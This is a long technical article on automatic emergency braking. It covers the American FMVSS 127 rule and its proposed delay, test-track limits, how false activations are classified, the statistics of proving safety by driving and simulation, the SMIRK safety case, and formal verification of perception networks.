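Carmakers objected most to the ban on any contact. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow impacts at up to 10 km/h, partly because they expected the ban to cause more false activations. The agency refused. It estimated that allowing such impacts in the pedestrian tests would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death a year.

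Judging by the stopping formula, the allowance would probably not have helped carmakers much either. Stopping from 10 km/h at 8 m/s² takes only half a metre. At 80 km/h, a car that was allowed to hit the dummy at 10 km/h could therefore brake just 0.02 seconds later, too little to make much difference to false activations. The allowance would also be too small to cover the variation that the Alliance described, in which temperature changes alter the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres, because a car that is three metres short of the distance it needs would hit the dummy at 25 km/h.

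The industry also wanted to allow repeat attempts, so that a car could pass by succeeding in, for example, five runs out of seven. FMVSS 127 has no such provision, so a single contact is a failure. The standard sets no limit on the number of runs, although people sometimes describe it as "one run per test", and the Alliance complained that testers could repeat a test until the car failed. NHTSA explained that its older brake standard allows several attempts because human test drivers need practice to get the best out of the brakes, whereas in AEB tests the car or a robot does the braking.

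That answer deals with variability in the driver but not in the system. The Alliance pointed to agency tests at 16 to 40 km/h in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. Even a deterministic system can vary this way, because no two runs produce exactly the same images.

With such variation, whether a car passes depends on how many times testers repeat the run. A car that avoids the dummy 98 per cent of the time will almost certainly pass one run, but it has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without contact. A single clean run is weak evidence of reliability, since a car that hits the dummy one time in five still has an 80 per cent chance of passing.

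UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, is more lenient on both points. It allows some contact at closing speeds above 40 km/h. Testers run each scenario twice and may add a third run if one fails. The car needs two successes, and failed runs must remain a small share of the total. A car that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs has a 97 per cent chance of getting two successes in a scenario, compared with a 90 per cent chance of passing a single American run. The UN procedure is therefore less likely to fail a good system by chance, but it puts less pressure on manufacturers to build in a margin than the American one does.

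### Two tests for unnecessary braking

FMVSS 127 also has two tests in which the car should not brake, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across trenches, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. The plate reflects radar strongly, but cars can drive over it safely. In the other, the car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart, which leaves well over a metre on each side. The UN's 2014 regulation for heavy vehicles has a similar gap test at 50 km/h.

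In both American tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to whatever braking the driver applies. A system can therefore brake unnecessarily at 0.24 g for the last 1.6 seconds before the plate, slowing the car by about 14 km/h, and still pass.

The standard also fixes the speed, the plate and the gap, so a developer could program the software to recognise these two situations without making it any less likely to brake for a bridge or a road sign. NHTSA concedes that the two scenarios are "certainly not comprehensive" and describes them as a minimum. It chose them because it believes they are the most common and because they address known engineering problems. For everything else, it relies on defect investigations and recalls, such as Tesla's 2021 recall for unexpected braking. These can deal with faults that nobody anticipated, but only after the faults have reached the road.

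Nobody knows whether stricter avoidance tests will increase false activations. Toyota argued that higher test speeds force a system to brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver ahead intends to do. NHTSA replied that the carmakers had offered no data, but it had none either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate of false activations would stay the same. The agency considered this assumption safe because it estimated benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs.

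### How cars have performed

Results vary greatly with the difficulty of the test. America's consumer programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), added an automatic braking test in 2017, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles could pass it. Over 80 per cent of model year 2023 vehicles passed, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

Cars from the same period did worse in tests closer to FMVSS 127. The Alliance pointed out that, at 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the vehicles in NHTSA's research avoided the car ahead in every run. Even at 16 km/h, vehicles failed more than a quarter of the pedestrian runs. At 65 km/h in the dark, none avoided the pedestrian every time. The best vehicle made contact only in three of five runs behind a braking car, hitting the dummy car at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA took this as proof that the standard was achievable,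 since the vehicle cost less than average and its maker had not designed it for the rule.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided hitting it in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for model year 2024.

The next version of the consumer test is close to the federal standard. Under NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), a car must pass 19 conditions without driver braking and 17 with it, and testers run each condition once. They start at the lowest speed and stop at the first contact with the target. A car that is 98 per cent reliable in each condition has a 48 per cent chance of passing all 36. Manufacturers can submit their own results for credit. NHTSA has postponed the new tests from model year 2026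 to 2027.

Night tests give the clearest evidence about perception. When IIHS tested 23 vehicles with pedestrian braking in 2022, 19 did well in daylight but only four earned its top rating at night, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that most of the cars with the second-best rating avoided the dummy at lower speeds on high beams but struggled on low beams. Switching to low beams changes neither a car's stopping distance nor the distance at which it should brake, so the system most likely detected the pedestrian too late or not at all. The cars are now several years old, so these counts are a poor guide to current models, but night remains a weak point.

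### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give carmakers two more years to comply with FMVSS 127. The deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline remains law unless the agency adopts the change.

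NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. In preliminary consumer tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also wants to clarify how much the test speed may vary and add a procedure to check that a car detects and reports a fault in its braking system.

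Two years earlier, the same agency had cited rapid improvement in test results as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. It had also called the industry's concerns about false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking speculative, but has now asked for data on both. The request is sensible because neither side had figures in 2024, though that lack of data is not evidence that the industry was right.

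The Alliance, an industry group, also sued over the rule in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). It also cites NHTSA's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension an "unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group added that the government is hurrying self-driving cars onto the road, although they use automatic braking too.

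### What the test track leaves out

FMVSS 127 excludes many ordinary driving conditions so that results are repeatable. The road must be dry, even and almost level, with a friction coefficient of 1.02. The car has clean sensors and approaches in a straight line. Testers do not drive in rain, in fog or towards a low sun. The car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign, and apart from the dummies there is nothing within 7.4 metres of its path.

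The tests also leave out dusk and most streets with lamps. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and darkness tests allow at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. All tests with a vehicle ahead take place by day, so a car can comply without ever stopping for a stationary vehicle at night. Tests with a child pedestrian also take place only in daylight, and the standard has no scenario with a cyclist.

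These gaps would matter less if a formula described the whole system, because an engineer could then check just the worst combination of conditions. Perception can't be checked this way. A car that detects a pedestrian at 2,000 lux and at 0.2 lux will probably also detect one at 20 lux, but the two results do not prove it, because street lamps can create shadows and reflections that were absent from both tests.

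Production systems depend heavily on this kind of perception. The supplier Bosch told NHTSA it estimated that roughly 5 per cent of the AEB systems it supplies in the United States use a single camera and no radar. Such a system has to find the car ahead in the camera image. Systems with radar commonly use a camera too, to help tell pedestrians from other objects. Carmakers and suppliers seldom publish the design of this software, but neural networks have largely replaced older methods of finding people and vehicles in images.

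The carmakers' objections also show how much depends on perception. The Alliance argued that ordinary brake tests cannot predict AEB performance because AEB also needs a perception system, which adds variability. Volkswagen thought that the night tests might require infrared cameras. Glickenhaus, which builds about 30 cars a year, protested that calibrating the software takes millions of miles of driving. That mileage is useful for finding out what the sensors and software do in traffic, whereas working out a stopping distance takes far less driving.

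FMVSS 127 specifies what a car must do on the test track and leaves the sensors, software and brake timing to the manufacturer. This lets carmakers adopt better technology without waiting for a new rule. It also means that the tests show only how the car performs under the conditions tested. Predicting how it will perform on a wet street at dusk requires evidence about the particular perception software in that car.

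### Crashes on real roads

Crash statistics include the rain, dusk and curves that track tests leave out. In the largest study so far, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety combined carmakers' equipment records with police reports on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. AEB cut rear-end crashes by half and became more effective over the model years studied, according to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*.

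This is strong evidence that AEB prevents many crashes, even with systems that would fail FMVSS 127. But the result is an average over many models and conditions. A system that works well on dry roads and poorly in heavy rain can still halve the total, because most driving is done in the dry. A fall in rear-end crashes also doesn't measure how often systems brake when they shouldn't, and most false activations end without a police report. Crashes take years to accumulate, so the figures reflect the software that cars had at the time and cannot show whether last month's update made one model worse.

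### Deciding which activations were false

To count false activations, developers drive test cars in ordinary traffic and examine every time the system braked or would have braked. Deciding which of these were false is difficult because, if the driver brakes and there is no collision, the recording does not show whether there would have been one otherwise.

Researchers also disagree about what makes an activation necessary. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) identifies three definitions in use. Some researchers consider braking necessary if the driver would expect it, others if the situation was dangerous enough, and others only if a collision would have followed without it. People who label recordings by hand can judge the same scene differently. They may also judge braking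 necessary because the traffic happened to look dangerous, even though the system reacted to an object that did not exist.

Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed procedure based on the third definition. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when its system predicts a collision with a cyclist crossing 15 metres ahead. The driver brakes and the cyclist rides on. The analyst keeps the car's recorded path but replaces its recorded speed with the speed it would have had without braking, which puts it at the crossing point after 1.5 seconds. The analyst looks up where the cyclist was at that moment. If the car and cyclist would have overlapped, the prediction was right and braking was justified. If the cyclist had already cleared the lane, the activation was false.

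They tried this on a simplified braking system that brakes moderately when the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds, but only if the predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds. They replayed drone recordings of real traffic through it. The system could not change what happened in the recordings, so it only marked when it would have braked. They discarded 108 events because a road user left the recorded area too soon, and had 250 to classify.

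The number of false activations depended heavily on where the cars drove. There were none in almost 36,000 kilometres of motorway driving, but 169 in 602 kilometres at intersections, or one every 3.6 kilometres. A developer who tested only on motorways would have concluded that this system never brakes unnecessarily. The simplified system took positions and speeds directly from the recordings, without a camera or network, so its false activations came mainly from wrong predictions of where people would go. Better object recognition would not have prevented these.

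The procedure assumes that the other road user would have done the same whether or not the car braked. Betschinske and Peters consider this reasonable over a few seconds, but it can fail with pedestrians. Volkswagen told NHTSA that pedestrians may change their path to avoid a collision. If someone jumps back from an approaching car, the recording shows an empty lane and the procedure classifies the braking as false, even though many drivers would have wanted it. Betschinske and Peters accept such errors because they want any mistake to count a justified activation as false, never the reverse. They suggest combining the procedure with human judgement.

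This caution increases the test distance. If a single activation is classified as false, the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets its target rises from about three times the target interval between false activations to about 4.7 times. For a target of one false activation per million kilometres, one doubtful verdict about a pedestrian would add about 1.7 million kilometres of driving.

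## Why learned perception has no complete test

Engineers can test a simple braking threshold completely, but not a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. They have no specification to compare its results with, and there are far too many possible images to test. A correct result on one image doesn't guarantee a correct result on another, and a test can run all of the code while leaving most of the network's behaviour unexamined.

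SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a simulator, is a good example because its developers published everything. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's complete safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### No formula defines a pedestrian

Suppose an engineer defines a pedestrian as a shape that is taller than it is wide, with a head at the top and two legs. This definition excludes a person in a wheelchair and a child whose legs are behind a parked car, but it includes a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Adding exceptions would help a little, but the engineer would still have to define "head" and "leg" in terms of pixel values.

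Developers therefore define pedestrians by example. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of images, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble theirs. Testers must then decide how closely the boxes must match for a detection to count as correct. They usually measure the match by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK's testers require a value of at least 0.5.

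Even that rule can give odd results. In one of Borg and colleagues' examples, the network drew a box around the visible part of a pedestrian, but the reference box was much larger because it included what was probably a single pixel further down. The overlap value was 0.3, so the test recorded a false detection, although braking for that person would have been right. This happened in a simulator that labels exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian. With real photographs, people draw the reference boxes, and they also make mistakes.

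### More images than anyone can test

SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels. If each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the realistic ones, for the same reason that nobody can write one that defines a pedestrian.

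Testers can instead describe scenes by a few properties. For scenes with a pedestrian, Borg and colleagues chose the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed and walking direction, and the car's speed. Each property had three to six options, giving 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of options occurred together at least once. Such a set can reveal a fault that occurs whenever a child is far away, but it may miss one that occurs only when the child is also running.

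Ten more properties with three options each, such as rain, glare and the colour of clothing, would raise the number of combinations to 143 million, and each combination would still cover countless different images.

### Nothing certain between two tested images

An engineer can check a stopping distance at its worst case because the required distance always rises with speed. A network's output follows no such rule. SMIRK's network reports a pedestrian when its confidence score reaches 0.448. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.7 at both 30 and 28 metres. The score could still be 0.3 at 29 metres, below the threshold, for example because the person's dark coat is now in front of a dark hedge.

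Many neural networks consist of simple units that each use one of two straight-line formulas, depending on whether the unit's input is above or below zero. Each combination of these formulas gives the whole network a different formula, and a small change in the image can switch many units from one formula to the other. The network's score can therefore rise and fall many times between two images. Bound propagation, which computes limits on the score for a whole range of inputs, can rule this out for some small, precisely described changes, but not for all the ways two street scenes can differ.

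### Running all the code proves little

Five tests were enough to show that each of the radar rule's four conditions can change its decision. The same method does not work for a neural network. SMIRK's network has 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, but the code that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. Processing one picture of a pedestrian on an empty road runs nearly all of that code. With random weights, the network could not recognise anything, but the test would still achieve the same coverage.

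Some researchers instead measure neuron coverage, the share of the network's calculating units that at least one test has activated. Borg and colleagues describe two tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, that generate images to increase this share. These images are more varied and do reveal errors, but full neuron coverage is still far from a complete test. A single image could be enough to cover a hundred units, but those units have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive.

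### Edge cases are rare one by one and common together

An edge case is an unusual situation that developers have barely tested or never thought of. In November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that cars drove past ramp-closure signs. NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's taxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update and a recall of 3,067 cars, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

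These were failures of complete driving systems, and perception may not have caused them. A car can miss a sign, or detect it and then plan the wrong manoeuvre. Perception is a more likely cause of the trouble that model year 2025 cars had in low light in NHTSA's consumer tests.

Edge cases are a statistical problem as well as a technical one. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million kilometres on average. The car will then meet an unusual situation about every 1,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres will have about 1,000 such encounters, covering roughly 950 kinds. Even if the developers fix all of those, a car will still meet an unfixed kind about every 1,100 kilometres.

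Customers drive much further than test fleets. If a million of them drive 15,000 kilometres a year, each of the 10,000 kinds of edge case will occur about 1,500 times a year. In reality some kinds are far more common than others, so early testing removes more of the risk than in this example, and progress then slows. Developers have to estimate how often the remaining edge cases will cause a failure, because they can't eliminate them all.

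### The rule of three

The simplest such estimate uses a test without any failures. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

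*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. If the true probability were higher than that, a test with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For the same reason, a fleet must drive about three times the target interval between false activations, without a false activation, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target.

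If a network finds the pedestrian in all of 10,000 test images, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.03 per cent. At ten images per second, a network with that miss rate would miss a pedestrian in view about once every five and a half minutes. This figure is not an accident risk, because a single missed image rarely matters if the next one is right.

The trials also have to be independent, but neighbouring images in a video are almost identical. SMIRK's final test data include 202,712 images with a pedestrian, drawn from only 1,848 simulated scenes. If the network had found the pedestrian in every image, the rule would give a limit of 0.0015 per cent with each image counted as a trial, but 0.16 per cent with each scene counted as one.

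The scenes show only three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. For estimating what share of people in general the network would fail to recognise, *n* is therefore 3. The approximation does not work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a limit of 63 per cent. More images of the same three people would not lower that limit.

A clean test also loses its value if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes. They have then chosen a version that happens to suit the test images, and it may do worse on new ones.

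### How far a fleet would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to fully driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

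Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over 5 billion miles (8 billion kilometres), human drivers would have about 54 fatalities and the driverless cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance alone, so the difference is barely large enough to be convincing, and the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which would take more than 500 years.

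*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This makes little difference with 43 expected deaths, but it matters for much safer cars. If the death rate were 80 per cent lower, Kalra and Paddock's formula for a proven improvement would give about 78 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles. The zero-death figure does not rely on the normal distribution, so it is the more dependable minimum.

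Such distances no longer look impossible. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the minimum needed if no deaths occur. But Waymo drove most of those miles after it began carrying passengers, and it is unclear how much miles driven with older software count as evidence for the current version.

Driving is a particularly slow way to measure how often emergency braking fails to activate when it should, because these failures can only occur in an emergency. Suppose a car comes close to hitting a pedestrian once every 500,000 kilometres. To show that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of these emergencies, a fleet would need to encounter 300 of them without a miss, which would take about 150 million kilometres.

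### What simulation saves and what it assumes

A simulator can produce those 300 emergencies without the uneventful driving in between and without endangering anyone. It can also concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of real emergencies happen on wet nights. A random sample of 3,000 emergencies would include about 30 of these. Even if the system handled them all, the upper limit on its failure rate for wet nights would be about 10 per cent. If it handled 1,000 simulated wet-night emergencies without a failure, the limit would drop to 0.3 per cent. A random sample would have to include 100,000 emergencies to contain that many on wet nights.

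To estimate the overall failure rate, testers multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs on real roads, then add the results. This only works if they know these frequencies and their list of conditions is complete. If the list covers 99 per cent of real emergencies, the system could fail in all of the remaining 1 per cent and the simulated result would not change.

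Testers can also use an algorithm to search for scenes in which the system fails. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it does not give a failure rate, because the scenes are not a random sample. For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply if the search finds no failures.

The simulated images must also affect the network in the same way as real ones. A picture that looks convincing to a person can differ from a photograph in details that change the network's output. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests as a supplement to driving, but expect some uncertainty to remain until the cars are in public use.

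### An argument in place of a specification

Standards for learned components leave the specification problem unsolved and require developers to explain why their evidence is good enough without a full specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges in its introduction that it cannot set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It provides principles for an assurance argument that developers must construct for their own project. ISO has had the document marked for revision since February 2026.

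*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises how developers set requirements for a learned component. They start from what the vehicle needs the component to do and which inputs it may receive, then add requirements for weaknesses found through analysis or in use. For a pedestrian detector, "do not hit pedestrians" might become a limit on the number of consecutive images in which the detector misses someone within 50 metres. After release, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the manufacturer to collect data from the road and periodically reassess the safety argument.

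ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this step as the weak point and argues that it has not been done for cars that drive themselves in certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Without it, a network can meet its target without anyone knowing whether the target was strict enough.

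AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a more detailed procedure. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduce it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* as a set of argument patterns together with a process for producing the evidence. There are six stages:

1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
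2. Turn these into measurable requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect suitable data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument, and the full process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. For example, SMIRK's developers required the network to detect pedestrians up to 80 metres away, so their data had to include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away. An assessor can follow this reasoning and object to any part of it, such as the choice of people in the images. This helps the assessor find gaps in the evidence, although following AMLAS does not fill them.

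### SMIRK's safety case

A group of Swedish companies and research institutions developed SMIRK and applied AMLAS to it. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a network called YOLOv5. If the network finds a pedestrian, the software checks that the image is familiar enough to trust and that the detection is physically plausible. If both are true, the car brakes fully. Four seconds is much earlier than the one to two seconds typical of production systems, and a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in that time.

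The safety case covers only driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues placed each in 616 scenes and added 100 scenes with simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, for which the car should not brake. They used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final test, so the figures in the final test were new to the network. Engineers from a company that had not trained the network ran the final test.

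The check for unfamiliar images uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image around the detected object to about 3 per cent of its size and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned only from the training images, so it usually reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK ignores the object from then on. The check was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK applies it only to objects at least 10 metres away.

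The final test produced the following results.

| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians as a share of all images, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

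The network alone produced too many false detections. Within 80 metres, the check cut them from 330 to 23 by rejecting all the simple shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number missed from 210 to 2,972.

The last row has two limits because the safety case is inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1 per cent of sequences, but the table of results allows up to 3 per cent. SMIRK with its check has two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so Borg and colleagues' conclusion that it meets all its requirements is true only if 3 per cent is the right limit.

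Over all distances, the check caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of these were images of the construction worker. His work clothes were probably unfamiliar, because the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The check was supposed to make the system safer, but it mostly rejected a person who works on the road. The overall miss rate does not show this because it combines all types of person.

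People at the edge of the image were also difficult to detect. The network found only 84 per cent of pedestrians who were entering or leaving the camera's view, and the check reduced this to 78 per cent. A person who steps into the road from the side first appears at the edge.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with simple shapes, nor in 13 slightly altered versions of them. Even if these were 26 independent and randomly chosen trials, the upper confidence limit on the rate of false activations for such objects would be about 11 per cent.

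Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions, but they stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not established how much of the safety case would carry over to one. They are also cautious about the low rate of false detections, because their simulator contains only what someone put there, whereas a real country road has dogs, road signs and shadows. All pedestrians in the simulator share one radar signature and all the simple shapes share another, so more realistic radar data might have changed the test results.

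### When statistical evidence is enough

Engineers rarely have complete tests for other parts of a car either, and they rely on statistics for many of them. For example, they don't test every brake disc until it breaks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly found its statistical methods largely applicable whether or not a component uses machine learning. It recommends additional care with learned components because of overfitting, in which a model fits its development data too closely and does worse on new data.

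A complete test is too much to demand, but engineers know more about a brake disc than its test results. They know from physics how heat, load and wear weaken it, so they can test the extremes and draw conclusions about the conditions in between. Kalra and Paddock make a similar point about airbags, whose operating conditions engineers can define well and recreate in a laboratory. Engineers have to rely much more on test results when they assess a perception network.

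Statistics are enough when the trials resemble real use, are independent, and are numerous enough to show that the failure rate is acceptable. The acceptable rate depends on what the system is for. If a driver remains responsible, emergency braking that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians is still very useful, and 60 independent emergencies without a miss are enough to show that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. To show fewer than one false activation per million kilometres, a manufacturer needs 3 million kilometres of representative driving without one, which is expensive but feasible. Nobody can use this method to show before release that a system lowers the death rate.

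Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on comparable routes. This is strong evidence of safety in the cities where the taxis operate. But Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, so the figures don't apply to unmapped country roads.

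## What can be proved about a perception network

Testing a perception network on images shows how it handles those images and, with enough of them, roughly how often it fails. A mathematical proof can cover every image in a set, including images nobody has tested. The difficulty is describing a set that contains what a camera will record on the road but is simple enough for a computer to analyse.

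### Pushing an interval through a network

Bound propagation takes a range of inputs and computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed. Suppose a tiny network gives a confidence score for a pedestrian, and its only input is the strength of the fog, *x*, from 0 for clear air to 1 for thick fog. It has two neurons of a very common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

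*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

score = 0.8 − 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*

The software reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.3, and an engineer wants to prove that it does so at every fog strength. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, so do *a* and *b*. The lowest score would be 0.2, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the highest would be 1.2, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The proof fails because 0.2 is below 0.3. But *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 never occur together, because *b* is also 1 when *x* is 1. The true scores range from 0.5 to 0.8.

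Splitting the input range removes much of this error:

| Fog strength *x* | *a* | *b* | Limits on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.7 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.75 |

All three lower limits are above 0.3, and the three ranges cover every fog strength, so the proof is complete. The score is 0.8 in clear air and 0.6 in thick fog, but it drops to 0.5 halfway between, which would not have been found by testing only the two extremes.

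A method called CROWN gets better limits by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. Here *b* is never less than 2*x* − 1, so the score is never less than 0.8 − 0.6*x* + 0.4(2*x* − 1), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2*x*. That is at least 0.4, so no splitting is needed. The line 1.5*x* − 0.75 also never rises above *b*, and using it raises the limit to 0.5, the true minimum. Newer versions of CROWN search for the best lines automatically.

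A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating the inputs that switch it on separately from those that leave it off. Splitting on many neurons in a large network can produce an enormous number of cases, so the verifier needs tight bounds to rule most of them out early.

The computed limits may be too wide but never too narrow, so the network may still be safe if a proof fails, unless the verifier finds an actual input that breaks the requirement.

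### Small pixel changes and real weather

Researchers usually apply these methods to the set of images in which every pixel is within a fixed amount of its value in a given photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an allowance of 1/255 is one step of brightness, too small to notice. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, a proof for this set means that no such change can make the network miss the pedestrian, even if an attacker chooses the change. The proof doesn't cover fog or darkness, which change many pixels by far more than one step.

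Raising the allowance until the set includes a night-time image doesn't work. With an allowance of 0.5, the set around any photograph contains a plain grey picture, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. A good detector should not find a pedestrian in a plain grey picture, so the engineer would be trying to prove something false. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) makes the same objection, that a set large enough to include night also includes images no camera can form.

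Even when the input is allowed to change only slightly, the provable bounds on a network's output can be too wide to be useful. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a network with 234,136 parameters that finds the centre of a toy road in an image 112 pixels wide. When they allowed the normalised pixel values to change by 0.001, their verifier could prove only that the network would place the centre between pixels 9 and 107. Training the network to resist small changes made the bounds slightly wider. They took the result as a sign that the network was sensitive, but the bounds may have been much wider than the range of outputs the network could actually produce.

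### One dial from clear weather to fog

Ghalan and colleagues described bad weather with a single number instead. Their networks steer a simulated car directly from the camera image, without producing a list of objects first. They rendered each view of the road in clear weather, then again from exactly the same position in fog, at night or with a low sun. They blended the two images with a dial, *s*:

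image(*s*) = clear image + *s* × (degraded image − clear image)

The variable *s* sets the strength of the fog or darkness, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for full strength. At each road position, the verifier has to cover one unknown number, *s*, instead of thousands of pixel values.

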